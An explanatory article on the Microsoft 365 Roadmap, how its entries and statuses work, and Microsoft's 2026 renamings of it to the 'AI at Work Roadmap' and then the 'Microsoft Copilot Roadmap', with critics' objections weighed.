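# Microsoft's renaming of the Microsoft 365 Roadmap to the "AI at Work Roadmap"

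## What the Microsoft 365 Roadmap is and how it works

The Microsoft 365 Roadmap is a web page where Microsoft lists features it plans to add, or has recently added, to Microsoft 365, its subscription suite of office software. The suite includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook for email and calendars, and Teams for chat, calls and meetings. Anyone can read the page for free and without an account. Microsoft renamed it the AI at Work Roadmap on 25 August 2026, and by 20 November had renamed it again, to the Microsoft Copilot Roadmap.

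Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants, which work inside programs such as Word and Outlook and in an app of their own. An agent is AI software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as collecting figures from several files and drafting a report from them. Dynamics 365 is Microsoft's family of business applications for areas such as sales, finance and customer service. Power Platform lets people build their own apps with little code, and Dataverse stores data for both Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. When Microsoft announced the renaming, it also said that features of Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Dataverse would be added to the roadmap.

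### Who reads it, and why

In its guide to the page, *Use the AI at Work Roadmap*, Microsoft (2026) says the roadmap is for "IT professionals, business decision makers, and anyone else who's interested" and is meant to help customers plan, tell their staff about changes and get full use of their subscription. In its notice of the August renaming, Microsoft (2026) described the audience more specifically as administrators (the people who manage Microsoft 365 for an organisation), other IT professionals, change management teams, and decision makers who use the roadmap for planning.

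These people need advance notice because organisations that subscribe to Microsoft 365 mostly don't choose when new features arrive. Microsoft runs the service and switches features on, often with a default setting already in place. In May 2026, Teams began moving muted chats into a separate section at the bottom of the chat list. Topedia's *New dedicated sections in Teams for muted and meeting chats* (2026) described the change for administrators whose users might have noticed it. A user who isn't expecting the change may well think a conversation has vanished and ring the help desk. An administrator who knows a month ahead can warn both the staff and the help desk. Ohio State University's *Upcoming Microsoft Updates* (2026) is a typical notice of this kind. Dated 29 June, it covers changes due over the following months in Teams, SharePoint, Outlook and the task manager Planner, including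 the retirement of older tools.

Barber (2026), a manager on Microsoft's change management team, wrote in *Modernizing Change Management for Microsoft 365 Customers* that the constant evolution of Microsoft 365 makes it "challenging for IT admins to keep up". His colleague Brian McGough said on the podcast *Microsoft Teams Insider* that Message Center, the notice board in the administrators' portal, had grown from 50 posts a month to over 225.

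Microsoft helps users handle the volume of roadmap entries partly by letting AI tools read them. It runs a free server, with no login, that covers the roadmap and the equivalent list of changes to Azure, its cloud computing platform. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI tools query outside data. A user who has connected an AI assistant to the server can ask in plain words which Teams features are due in June, or what the status of a given ID is, and the assistant fetches the matching entries. Microsoft refreshes the data daily.

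### The parts of an entry

Each feature has its own entry, shown on the page as an expandable card. Microsoft's Outlook entry "Change the organizer of a meeting" (2026) is short enough to reproduce in full, as it read when Microsoft added it on 17 August 2026.

| Part | In this entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 569431 | A number unique to the entry, and the surest way to find it |
| Product | Microsoft 365, Outlook | The programs or services that get the feature |
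| Description | A user can transfer a meeting, or a recurring series, to a colleague, who must accept it | What the feature does, in Microsoft's words |
| Status | In development | How far the feature has come towards full release |
| Release phase | General Availability | The kind of release: a preview, an early release to volunteers, or the full release |
| Platform | Web | Where the feature runs; other entries have Desktop, Mac, iOS or Android |
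| Cloud instance | Worldwide, GCC, GCC High, DoD | Which of Microsoft's separate clouds will get it |
| Date | September 2026 | The month in which Microsoft expects general availability |

Most companies, schools and charities use the cloud instance that Microsoft labels "Worldwide (Standard Multi-Tenant)". A tenant is one organisation's isolated portion of the service. GCC, GCC High and DoD are dedicated government clouds that meet different levels of compliance rules. Features often reach them on a different schedule or not at all, so an administrator at a government agency has to check this field first.

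The release phase may be general availability, Microsoft's term for the production release, which it supports for all intended users. A preview or a Targeted release may come first. Organisations opt in to Targeted release for either all of their users or a selected few. For desktop programs such as Word and Excel, the release phase field also covers update channels, the different schedules on which copies receive new versions. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced further choices, which it applied first to Microsoft 365 Copilot: Frontier for early experiments, Standard for features as soon as they are generally available, and Deferred, which holds back eligible major features for 30 days.

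All this complicates the field planners most want to rely on, "Rollout Start." The date marks the beginning of a release, but the audience it refers to has varied. On Microsoft's *AI at Work Roadmap* page, as it stood in autumn 2026, the date referred to Targeted release if a feature had one, and Standard release followed. After Microsoft changed the heading to Microsoft Copilot Roadmap, the date referred only to Standard release, according to the note on the page. Neither definition gives the day a particular employee will see something new.

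An entry's description sometimes also mentions features planned for later. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) added an entry for a command that lets administrators change a meeting's organiser, which is useful when the original organiser has gone on leave or moved to a new role. In the description, Microsoft promised a later feature that would let users make the change themselves, with the new organiser's acceptance. That feature is evidently entry 569431, which Microsoft added six months later. An organisation deciding in February whether to write a permanent help desk procedure for such requests therefore had a reason not to write one.

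### What the statuses mean

Microsoft's guide defines three statuses. *In development* means that Microsoft is still building and testing the feature, though some customers in a preview programme may already have it. *Rolling out* means that the feature has begun to reach "applicable customers" but not all of them have it yet. *Launched* means that all applicable customers have it.

Because Launched refers only to "applicable" customers, a feature for Macs in the Worldwide cloud can be Launched while a Windows user, or a Mac user in a government cloud, does not have it. Office Watch's *AI at Work Roadmap* (2026), an article on a site for users of Microsoft's office software, describes Launched as having arrived, "though possibly not for everyone".

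When Microsoft opens a feature to the public for trial, it adds a Preview tag and a "Preview Available" date to the entry but leaves the status at In development. The status tracks only progress towards the production release. Microsoft is still validating a preview feature and may change it before that release, so the feature does not yet count as rolling out. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's Outlook entry (2025) for "Mail Merge (Advanced)", a tool that puts each recipient's name into a mass email, gave August for the preview and September for general availability. Under this rule, the entry would stay In development throughout August, while some customers were already using the feature.

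Microsoft has not always been so clear about the rule. An older Microsoft guide defined In development as "not available to customers". By November 2024, when Microsoft's blog published *Using the Microsoft 365 Roadmap* (pri2agarwalz, 2024), the definition allowed for previews. Microsoft still sometimes makes mistakes. In February 2026, it apologised for marking a SharePoint page component for frequently asked questions as Launched when it was only in preview, according to CloudScout (2026), which publishes weekly lists of changes to the roadmap. Microsoft moved the component back to In development and said it expected general availability later in the year.

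The roadmap also has a fourth label, Cancelled, which the guide doesn't define. For example, in November 2025 Microsoft (2025) added an entry for a wizard to help frontline workers set up Teams on their own phones. The wizard was still listed as In development in April 2026, but Microsoft had cancelled it by 20 July.

### From In development to Launched, and back again

Microsoft displays only the current version of each entry. The Microsoft 365 Message Center Archive, a searchable website, keeps copies of earlier versions, which readers can use to trace a feature's history.

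Roadmap entry 561028, an improvement to call transfers in Teams Phone, went uneventfully from first appearance to full release in 52 days. Microsoft (2026) added it on 27 April 2026 for desktop and Mac users in the Worldwide cloud, with the status "In development". The 1 June version listed it as "Rolling out", and Microsoft (2026) marked it "Launched" on 18 June.

The "Rolling out" stage can last much longer. Microsoft's Outlook entry (2026) for "Clear & Flag Actions", which adds to the rules that sort incoming mail, dates from 8 January. It was marked "Rolling out" by 27 February and "Launched" only on 30 July, five months later. The archive doesn't show whether the feature spread that slowly or someone updated the label late. Either way, an administrator who saw "Rolling out" in March could not have told users when to expect the feature.

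An entry's status can also return to an earlier stage. For example, entry 559605 covers two similar sections in Teams, one for muted chats and one for meeting chats. Microsoft (2026) added the entry on 1 April with a date of May 2026, and changed its status to Rolling out on 12 May. In July Microsoft withdrew the feature, apologised in the entry without explaining why, returned the status to In development and moved the date to September. It changed the status again on 15 October, restored In development four days later, and moved the date to January 2027 on 5 November. Organisations that had told their staff about the muted chats section in May had to explain its disappearance in July, and then had little firm information to give about its return.

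### The roadmap and Message Center

Microsoft uses the roadmap to publish its plans for customers in general, and Message Center to tell each organisation about the changes coming to it. Anyone can read the roadmap, but Message Center is restricted to people with a Microsoft 365 administrator role that gives access, as most do, and to colleagues they appoint as readers. Microsoft calls Message Center "the primary way we communicate the timing of individual changes" and tries to show each organisation only the posts that affect it.

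The roadmap and the Message Center have also overlapped since 2023. Foley (2023), a journalist who has long covered Microsoft, reported that customers wanted more detail about which features were coming and when, and that Microsoft was adding a release status for each organisation to its Message Center posts. These statuses resemble the roadmap's, with Scheduled in place of In development, but they apply to a single organisation, so a feature can be Rolling out on the roadmap and still Scheduled for a particular company. Microsoft first added the statuses for a limited number of features in Teams, Outlook on the web and the administrators' portal.

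For example, the roadmap entry for the muted-chats feature gives only "January 2027", while the Message Center notice from Microsoft (2026) gives a rollout from early to late January. In the notice, Microsoft also explains that chats in a user's Favorites stay where they are, and that administrators cannot control the new sections but may want to alert their help desk. The archive shows changes to the notice on 10 June, 6 July and 29 July with no matching change to the roadmap entry. On 19 October, Microsoft changed the entry's status but not the notice. Someone who follows only one of the two will sometimes miss changes.

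Message Center's dates are not guaranteed either. In the August version of the notice, Microsoft (2026) planned to begin again in early September and finish by the end of October, but it did neither. In its FAQ, Microsoft says it cannot tell an organisation the exact date of a change.

In a note at the top of the roadmap page, Microsoft describes the release dates as estimates and says that "all information is subject to change." Microsoft also says it removes information about a feature when the feature becomes generally available, is cancelled or is postponed, so a missing entry doesn't show which of these happened.

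Office Watch advises readers to treat the roadmap as "a long-range weather forecast rather than a delivery schedule", and to trust Message Center when the two disagree. The archive also tells visitors to treat their own organisation's Message Center as the source of truth. This is sound advice about dates, because a Message Center post applies to a particular tenant and usually gives a narrower window. It is less useful as a guide to the quality of the posts. In a comment under Barber's article, a reader, ViliusS, who had followed Message Center since it began, complained that most posts now "do not say anything real" and appeared to be written by AI. Barber replied that Microsoft uses AI to help draft the posts and that a person reviews every one.

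Message Center also cannot replace the roadmap for looking far ahead. Microsoft has promised at least 30 days' notice of major updates that require action, but the April 2026 entry in its *What's new in Message center* lists "launch-day announcements instead of early notifications" among the improvements. According to Barber, the new approach initially covers Copilot features. If Microsoft announces a feature in Message Center only on launch day, the roadmap may be the only place where an administrator could have learned about it earlier.

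## What changed between July and December 2026

Microsoft started adding products to the roadmap before it changed the name. From 2 July 2026 it used the roadmap to publish planned features for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and for its Sales, Finance and Service agents. Until then it had published them on Release Planner, its separate site for Dynamics 365, Power Platform and related products.

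Microsoft (2026) told administrators about the move on 3 July, a day after it began, in Message Center notice MC1413298, which it updated on 7 July. Existing Release Planner links would redirect to the roadmap, and all later updates for these products would appear there. Customers would lose some of Release Planner's planning tools, and Microsoft pointed them to the MCP server for "deeper tracking and analysis". Microsoft required no immediate action but advised people to update their bookmarks and any internal documents that mentioned Release Planner.

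The Microsoft 365 Roadmap kept its name for nearly eight weeks after products moved to it from Release Planner, so Microsoft could evidently widen the list without renaming it.

### The announcements of 25 August

On 25 August, Microsoft published two Message Center notices and an accompanying blog post. The first notice, MC1461528, announced that the Microsoft 365 Roadmap would be called the AI at Work Roadmap from that day. Microsoft described it as a "single destination" for upcoming features in Microsoft 365, Copilot, agents and "related AI-powered experiences". Microsoft said it would start adding entries for new Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Dataverse features in September.

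Microsoft also promised "no changes to how customers access, use, or consume roadmap information" and said no immediate action was required, but it recommended five actions. Three were about getting to know the page and its tools. The other two were to replace the old name in internal documents, bookmarks and training materials, and to check any links to Release Planner.

The second notice, MC1461529, announced a larger change for users of the business products. Microsoft had been publishing its plans for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform in two batches a year, called release wave 1 and release wave 2. Microsoft's *Release Planner Retirement* (2026) announced the end of that practice. Microsoft would not announce a second wave in September 2026. Instead, it would add each feature to the roadmap once it had committed to building it and was ready to share the plan. Release Planner would close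 on 15 November, and customers' saved views would not carry over.

Microsoft's blog post *One always-on roadmap* (2026) said that plans already public would move to the roadmap between September and November if their date for public preview or general availability was 1 June 2026 or later. Other plans would stay in the old release plans, which Microsoft kept on its documentation site, Microsoft Learn, for historical reference.

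Microsoft stressed in both the blog post and the second notice that it was changing only how it communicated its plans. Products with fixed release schedules would keep them, and Message Center's role would stay the same.

### When the name changed, and what stayed the same

Accounts of when Microsoft renamed the roadmap differ by two days. Microsoft updated its guide to the roadmap at 11:42 UTC on 25 August to describe the page as "formerly known as Microsoft 365 Roadmap". A copy of the renaming notice on DeltaPulse, a site that tracks Message Center, has a publication time of 15:17 UTC the same day. ERP Today's *Microsoft Ends Dynamics 365 Release Waves as Roadmap Planning Goes Continuous*, dated 26 August, already used the new name. Windows Latest (2026), a news site about Microsoft's products, reported on 27 August that Microsoft had "quietly announced" the change "earlier today", and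 most of the press coverage dates from that day.

The confusion probably arose because the page changed later than the notice. Microsoft had invited administrators to look at the roadmap "once the new panding becomes available", evidently a misprint for "branding", so the new heading may not have been up when the notice went out. Office Watch dates the announcement to 25 August and says the site was fully rebranded by 27 August. The writer at Windows Latest seems to have noticed the new heading first, wondered whether it was a bug, and then found the notice.

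In August the change was almost entirely in wording. Microsoft put the new name in the page's heading and title, in the guide, and on its monthly webinar about upcoming features. The web address stayed the same, and the three statuses kept their names and meanings. Readers still needed no account, and they could filter entries by the same fields as before, follow them by RSS (a feed that delivers new items automatically) and download them as a spreadsheet file. Jukka Niiranen, a consultant who writes a newsletter about Power Platform, looked at the site again six weeks later and found no significant changes to how it worked (*Do we have a roadmap now?*, 2026).

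Microsoft did not replace the old name everywhere. On 5 October the page's title was "AI at Work Roadmap | Microsoft 365", but the description that Microsoft supplied for search engines and link previews still began "The Microsoft 365 Roadmap lists updates", so a search result could have shown both names. The link in the site's main menu read "Product Roadmap". A menu on one of Microsoft's blogs used "AI for Work Roadmap", which doesn't match the name in either notice.

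### Did the business products arrive?

Microsoft had said the first entries would appear in September. Entries did appear, at least in part, but the evidence for them is much better for the end of November than for September.

The August webinar covered business products before the roadmap list was due to include them. A summary slide for the webinar, already titled "AI at Work Roadmap", had columns for Copilot, Copilot Studio and Dynamics 365. The Dynamics 365 column included an agent that guides new employees through their first tasks and a tool for working with suppliers. The slide was a selection of highlights, so a feature's appearance on it doesn't show that the feature had a roadmap entry. On 26 August, ERP Today described Dynamics 365 manufacturing features as already on the roadmap, including a Procurement Agent meant to detect supply risks early. Either a few entries had been added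 ahead of schedule or the article was describing promotional material elsewhere on the roadmap page.

On 9 October, Niiranen checked whether the September move had happened. Release Planner was still online, with a banner about its coming retirement. He had just added a switch to *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer*, his own viewer for the roadmap's data, that hides products such as Excel and leaves the business applications. The switch doesn't establish that the roadmap had entries for those applications by then, because it also keeps Copilot Studio, which had moved in July. Niiranen was still waiting to see "how Microsoft actually publishes data" before making the new viewer his main one.

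Firmer evidence comes from the roadmap's RSS feed, which the IT firm Winpro relays on its website. On 1 December Winpro's *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Features* showed ten items, all dated 30 November. Five were for business products:

- Three were for Power Automate, the part of Power Platform that automates routine tasks. One of them would let an automated task find a button on the screen by its appearance.
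- One was for Dynamics 365 Customer Insights, and would show administrators how much of their organisation's data allowance it had used.
- One was for Dynamics 365 Project Operations, and would let a project have its own rules for time and expense claims.

The other five were for Teams, PowerPoint and Copilot. The business products made up half of that day's items, but ten items are too few to show their share of the whole roadmap. None of the ten was for Dataverse, though the roadmap may still have included Dataverse entries.

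The feed also doesn't distinguish new plans from old ones that Microsoft moved across. The Project Operations item has a general availability date of June 2027 and a preview date of December 2025, almost a year before the item's own date. It may be an older plan moved from Release Planner because of its 2027 date, or a new plan in which someone typed 2025 instead of 2026.

Microsoft closed Release Planner on schedule. On 14 November, a day before the deadline, it added the line "Release Planner is now retired" to the top of its second notice. It also gave the address of a new Microsoft Learn page where customers could check the availability of Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Copilot Studio. Microsoft didn't say in the update how many entries had moved, or whether all the eligible ones had.

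### The second renaming, in November

Between 14 and 20 November, Microsoft renamed the roadmap again, to "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap", after about twelve weeks as the "AI at Work Roadmap". Under its August timetable, the roadmap was to become the company's main public source of plans by 15 November. Dated copies of the page show the earlier heading on 5 October, 19 October and 14 November, and the new one on 20 November and 6 December. The new heading also appeared on Microsoft's pages for Australia on 29 November and New Zealand on 30 November, so it was not a test confined to American visitors.

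The two copies closest to the change, from 14 November and 20 November, differ as follows.

| Part of the page | 14 November | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | AI at Work Roadmap | Microsoft Copilot Roadmap |
| Line below the heading | "from core apps to Copilot and agents" | The same |
| What "Rollout Start" refers to | Targeted release if there is one, otherwise Standard release | Standard release |
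| Latest announcement | 29 October | 17 November |
| Monthly webinar | AI at Work roadmap webinar | The same |
| Link in the site menu | Product Roadmap | The same |

The announcements listed on the page help to date the new heading. On 14 November Microsoft had not yet listed its news of 5 and 11 November. By 20 November it had added both, along with three items from Ignite, its conference for business and technical customers, which opened on 17 November. Microsoft seems to have made all these changes, including the new heading, in a single update on or after 17 November, but it could have changed the heading separately at any point in those six days.

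Microsoft gave no reason on the page for the new name, and it appears to have published no notice of the change. In August, by contrast, administrators received a notice with a schedule, a list of the people affected and recommended actions. In November, someone who had followed those recommendations and put "AI at Work Roadmap" into a training manual would have had to visit the page to learn that the name was obsolete.

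Microsoft gave no reason for choosing the November name, and only a resemblance links it to earlier criticism. On 27 August, Windows Central's opinion piece *I can't believe Microsoft is this desperate to push AI* asked why Microsoft, if it had to mention AI, didn't choose "Microsoft 365 Copilot Roadmap", which is the November name with "365" added. Copilot was an obvious choice anyway, since it was already the company's main AI brand. The writer probably wouldn't have welcomed the new name either, having said of the suggested one, "I'd still hate the change".

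The timing fits better with Microsoft's wider use of the Copilot name that autumn. In July, Microsoft used the name "Microsoft 365 Copilot" when it announced new AI models for its assistant on the roadmap page. In September it used both that name and the shorter "Microsoft Copilot", and on 11 November it used the shorter one. On 9 October it announced "Office in Copilot", which lets people create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files inside the Copilot app. The company's main Ignite post about these products, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026), appeared on the Microsoft Copilot Blog, whose menu lists Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams alongside Copilot Studio and other AI products. If Microsoft was coming to treat Copilot as the name for its office software in general, a "Copilot Roadmap" would be a natural next step. This is an inference from how Microsoft used the name elsewhere,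 and Microsoft has not confirmed it.

Like the first renaming, the second was incomplete. On 6 December the page headed "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap" still advertised the "AI at Work roadmap webinar". In early December the notice about Release Planner, which Microsoft had revised only days before the name changed, still directed customers to the AI at Work roadmap. The Australian and New Zealand pages had the new heading above a mixture of old and new text. Both listed Copilot Managed Runtime, a service for hosting customer-built apps, as "Now available" and, further down, as "Coming soon".

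## Microsoft's reasons and the critics' objections

Microsoft explained at some length why it was putting more products on one roadmap but said much less about why it chose the name "AI at Work". Most of the criticism was about the name, so the critics were often responding to a reason Microsoft had given for adding products to the roadmap.

### The reasons Microsoft stated

Microsoft argued for the change most fully in the blog post that accompanied the August notices. It wrote that "few organizations run a single Microsoft product in isolation", and that customers increasingly use Dynamics 365, Power Platform, Microsoft 365, Copilot and their own agents together. Previously, anyone planning for several of these products had to follow more than one list. With a single roadmap, they could see all the plans in one view, filter them to the products their organisation uses, and plan across those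 products.

Some of Microsoft's 2026 releases depend on products from both lists. Its August webinar slides included plugins that connect Copilot Cowork, an agent that plans and carries out whole pieces of work, with Dynamics 365 software for sales, customer service and operations. A company that wants its sales staff to use such a plugin needs to know what is planned for both Copilot and Dynamics. In October, Microsoft introduced a post about its sales and service software with the line "The traditional boundaries of business applications are disappearing." Microsoft was describing products it sells, and its August post gave no figures for how many customers combine them.

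Microsoft argued that ending the release waves would put most features on the roadmap sooner and let customers follow them from "In development" to "Launched". It acknowledged that the waves had given organisations a useful fixed time, twice a year, to gather the people concerned and plan ahead. It advised customers to set up their own monthly or quarterly review instead.

Microsoft also promoted the roadmap as data that customers could use in their own tools, for example by having an AI assistant draft planning documents from the MCP server. Niiranen's *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer*, which was built outside Microsoft, takes its records from the same server. This access is useful to an organisation that keeps its own list of changes, but it is unrelated to the renaming, because Microsoft was already recommending the server in July, when the page was still called the Microsoft 365 Roadmap.

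### The reasons Microsoft left unstated

In the renaming notice, Microsoft described the new name and the wider list together under "What and why", but didn't say that the wider list required a new name. Windows Latest and Windows Central both took the wider list to be the reason for the new name, which is a natural reading.

The argument is a good one for a broader name, but that name didn't have to mention AI. Microsoft 365 is the name of a subscription that doesn't include Dynamics 365, so a finance manager who works only in Dynamics 365 would have little reason to look for its plans on a Microsoft 365 Roadmap. The link in Microsoft's site menu read "Product Roadmap", which would have covered everything on the list.

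The most likely explanation for the new name is that Microsoft was using "AI at Work" as the name for a part of its business. Jared Spataro signed a September letter to customers as "Chief Marketing Officer, AI at Work", and the letter appeared on Microsoft's "AI at Work Blog". The monthly webinar also had the name, and one of its August slides offered resources "across AI at work areas", which were Copilot, Copilot Studio and Dynamics 365. If this explanation is right, Microsoft named the roadmap after the group of products it was meant to cover. But it isn't clear which use came first. Microsoft renamed the webinar along with the roadmap, and Spataro's letter is dated four weeks later, so the company may have adopted the phrase everywhere at about the same time.

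The letter is the best guide to what Microsoft meant by the phrase. Spataro (2026), in *Building the system for AI at work*, wrote that AI can now do "genuine, economically valuable work", and that the question for customers was how to use it safely, affordably and at scale. He said Microsoft would help in three ways:

- It would supply a platform, with AI models from several companies, AI built into the apps people already use, and tools for building and supervising agents.
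- It would charge a flat fee per employee for everyday use of Copilot, and charge for longer jobs by agents according to the work done.
- It would send engineers to work alongside customers' own teams.

In this sense, "AI at work" covers all the workplace software Microsoft sells, including Word and Outlook, because people will use AI inside them. A roadmap for that software could reasonably include an Outlook feature with no AI in it. However, Spataro didn't mention the roadmap, and an administrator who had never read Microsoft's marketing would take the phrase in its ordinary sense.

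### Whether a wider list needed a new name

In its article of 1 September, Office Watch distinguished the renaming from the addition of the business products more clearly than the other critics did. It called the addition "genuinely useful" but said that it "did not require renaming anything".

Microsoft had done this in July with Copilot Studio and three agents. The best reply is that those products are closely related to Copilot, which people use inside Microsoft 365, whereas Dynamics 365 includes software for running supply chains and managing project costs. The old name becomes more misleading as the list moves further from office software. Sean Endicott of Windows Central, the harshest critic, accepted similar reasoning about an earlier name change. He wrote that replacing "Office" with "Microsoft 365" had drawn criticism but "at least made sense", because the suite included software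 that wasn't part of Office. By that standard, a broader name for the roadmap was defensible in August, though not necessary.

Office Watch also disputed Microsoft's assurance that customers didn't need to do anything, which it said "isn't entirely true". Microsoft had ruled out only "immediate" action. But in its notice about Release Planner, Microsoft told organisations that used the old site for planning that they "will need to transition to the AI at Work roadmap". They had until November, and would have had to move even if the roadmap had kept its name, because Release Planner was closing.

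### The loss of a familiar name

Mayank Parmar, the founder and editor-in-chief of Windows Latest, often consults the roadmap for his job and objected to the new name. He argued that the old name made it clear that the page listed updates to Microsoft 365 products, and that it was what people would type into a search engine. "AI at Work", he said, left the reader feeling "disconnected". He also thought the name clashed with how Microsoft sells its software, because customers can buy a basic subscription without the AI features. He foresaw "a hell of a problem" for older administrators who already struggle to keep up with changes, since they would look for the Microsoft 365 Roadmap and find a page with a different name and more products.

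Old bookmarks still worked, and Microsoft's search description of the page still included the old name, so search engines had text to match. This partly solves the search problem, but it doesn't establish how high the page ranked, or help an administrator who sees "AI at Work Roadmap" in a colleague's email and doesn't realise that it is the list they have used for years.

Parmar's point about subscriptions holds for only some customers. In November, the menu above the roadmap on Microsoft's site listed two plans for small businesses with names ending in "with Copilot", and plans for large organisations called E3 and E5, with no mention of Copilot in the name. For customers who had bought the AI features as part of the suite, the roadmap's new title referred to something they owned, but customers without those features had to look under an AI heading for changes to ordinary email and spreadsheets.

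Parmar overstated what Microsoft would add to the page. He wrote that "anything that is closely related to AI" would now be tracked there, whereas Microsoft had named three product families: Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Dataverse. He was probably misled by the phrase "related AI-powered experiences" in the notice, which could cover almost anything. *La dernière refonte de marque de Microsoft autour de l'IA*, an article on the French software developers' site Developpez.com, makes the same mistake, saying that the change is meant to bring together all innovations linked to AI.

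The mistake affects Parmar's complaint that AI products, including Copilot and agents, would crowd the page. Some of those were already there, and the products due in September were business applications with both ordinary and AI features. Someone who cared only about Word and Excel would still have more to scroll past, but much of it would be business software rather than AI.

Parmar wrote that such readers would need filters or third-party trackers. Office Watch gave similar advice more bluntly: "Filter aggressively or drown." Microsoft also recommended filters but presented them as one of the roadmap's strengths, while Parmar saw filtering as extra work that readers had not needed to do before. That work is small for readers who know how to filter, since they can set a filter once and bookmark the result.

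### A label on features that don't use AI

Endicott's main objection was that the name was false. He wrote that the roadmap contained thousands of features that had nothing to do with AI and listed five recent ones, including support on certain meeting-room devices for breakout rooms, which split a Teams meeting into smaller groups. He acknowledged that AI might have written some of the code or be working in the background, but doubted that anyone would call breakout rooms an AI feature.

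Endicott also wrote, incorrectly, that the roadmap already covered Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Dataverse. Microsoft had scheduled those entries for September, and Parmar wrote the same day that the page didn't yet have updates beyond Microsoft 365. The error doesn't weaken Endicott's objection, because all five of his examples came from Teams and Outlook.

The most charitable reply is that a list's title can give its theme without describing every item. Microsoft put the words "from core apps to Copilot and agents" directly below the heading, so visitors who read one more line would learn that the page also covered ordinary apps. This is a fair defence of the title, but not of the summary in Microsoft's notice, where Microsoft said that the renamed roadmap "centralizes AI-powered innovation tracking". That phrase describes the page's purpose but leaves out every planned feature that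 has no AI in it.

Office Watch also objected to "at work", arguing that it made the roadmap appear to be only for business customers, when the list applied to consumers and schools as well. Microsoft has a better answer to this objection. It said in the note at the top of the page that the dates and descriptions were for "commercial features". A home user can learn from the roadmap what may be coming to Word, but Microsoft wrote the entries with organisations in mind. Schools plan by the roadmap as companies do, but the name fits them less well because many of the people who use their software are pupils.

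### The charge of desperation

Endicott also described Microsoft as "so desperate to prove it's an AI company" that it had put the label on features that didn't deserve it. He speculated that if every feature counted as AI, "metrics measuring AI use will trend upward". He gave no evidence that Microsoft intended this, and it is hard to see how the new name would raise those metrics, because renaming a roadmap doesn't change how often anyone uses Copilot.

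Endicott credited an earlier editorial by Usama Jawad of Neowin, another technology news site, and said he would "echo some of the same thoughts". Their agreement therefore carries less weight than if they had reached the same view independently.

The Developpez.com article makes a similar charge in its headline, calling the renaming an act of marketing desperation. Its summary says the renaming sent a clear message that Microsoft would keep force-feeding Copilot to users despite their massive rejection of it. The renaming itself didn't force Copilot on anyone, since it didn't install Copilot or turn on any features. Users tired of unwanted AI features might even find the roadmap helpful, because it gives them some warning of the next ones. The criticism is more reasonable if the name is only a sign of how Microsoft treats its customers elsewhere, but supporting that claim would require evidence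 beyond the renaming.

Office Watch gave "money and slow uptake" as a more specific explanation. In its view, Microsoft had invested enormously in Copilot, customers had been slow to adopt it, and the marketing department was looking for something to rename. It paraphrased the announcement as "Microsoft would like you to notice how much AI they have". Disappointing sales would give Microsoft a motive to promote AI wherever it could, but that doesn't show that this motive led to the new name.

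The new name could also have a simpler explanation, which is that a marketing group called AI at Work put its own name on a page about its products. Both explanations could be true, because a company that calls part of its business "AI at Work" has already made the choice the critics dislike. In his September letter, Spataro wrote of Microsoft, "We're purposefully understated," and said that the work of running a company "doesn't reward hype". That description is hard to reconcile with putting "AI" in the title of a list that includes features such as breakout rooms.

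Endicott thought the Copilot name would at least have been "somewhat consistent" with Microsoft's other products. The November name was close to his suggestion, though that doesn't show Microsoft was responding to him. Microsoft kept the wider list when it replaced the phrase "AI at Work", which shows that the list had never needed that phrase.

Microsoft had its own reasons to prefer the Copilot name by then. Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented Copilot as an operating system, the "new OS for work", at the Ignite conference in November. Spataro's post about Ignite appeared on the "Microsoft Copilot Blog", so "AI at Work" may have been going out of use outside the roadmap too.

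The November name doesn't fix the inaccuracy Endicott complained about either, and may make it worse. "AI at Work" could be read as a theme, but breakout rooms are not part of Copilot.

### Support from outside Microsoft

The closest thing to an independent defence came from Collab365 Spaces, a company that trains people who use Microsoft's tools. *Microsoft puts Power Platform on one shared AI roadmap* argued that a single list would let people who build apps for their own workplace, but aren't professional programmers, check all the related plans together. They had been piecing those plans together from release-wave documents, blog posts and notes for administrators, and could easily miss a change to Copilot or Dataverse.

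The same company was less favourable elsewhere. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft ends Power Platform release waves* (2026) calls the old wave pages imperfect but useful, because builders could see roughly what each season would bring "without hunting across product blogs". It says useful items would be "easier to miss" among unrelated ones on the new roadmap. In a version for Power Automate users, Collab365 Spaces warned of "silent misses" unless someone on the team took responsibility for checking.

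These accounts differ on how scattered the old information was, probably because that depended on what the reader followed. A builder who needed only Power Platform news had a convenient list twice a year, while one who also followed Copilot had to look in several places and gained more from the merger. In all three pieces, the company supported or questioned the merged list, but it did not defend the words "AI at Work" in any of them.

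The roadmap page is intended mainly for administrators, but Parmar, Endicott and Office Watch did not quote any. Parmar's prediction that older administrators would struggle is plausible, but Parmar is a journalist and made it within two days of the announcement, before the business products were due to arrive.

### The three points in dispute

Neither side denied that a single list could be useful, and Office Watch said it was. They disagreed about accuracy, the burden on users and whether Microsoft was promoting AI too heavily.

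The roadmap included many features without AI. Whether "AI at Work" was still an accurate name depends partly on how many there were, and Endicott's five examples aren't enough to determine that.

Microsoft said that customers could carry on as before and would find planning easier. Critics expected confusion over the name and a longer list to search. Collab365 Spaces expected some readers to miss things that the old release waves would have shown them.

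The dispute about promotion is over whether Microsoft chose the name because it already used the phrase for this group of products, or because it wanted to push AI on people who had come to the page for something else.

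## Did the name describe what was on the list?

In its August notice, Microsoft said the wider roadmap would make it easier to follow its "business applications, productivity, and AI portfolio". Of those three kinds of product, the new name mentioned only AI. How well the name fitted therefore depends on how much of the list was about AI, and neither Microsoft nor its critics seem to have published a count.

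### Endicott's five entries

For his Windows Central article, Endicott filtered the roadmap to show only what Microsoft had added or updated in the past week. These were the five entries he listed:

- Support for coordinated meetings on Teams Rooms on Android, a version of Teams for meeting-room devices.
- Support for breakout rooms on the same devices.
- An option to hide the organiser's name in the calendar view on those devices and on Teams panels, the touchscreens outside meeting rooms.
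- A way to manage several Outlook inbox rules at once.
- A way for Teams users in government clouds to report a message or an outsider as a security concern.

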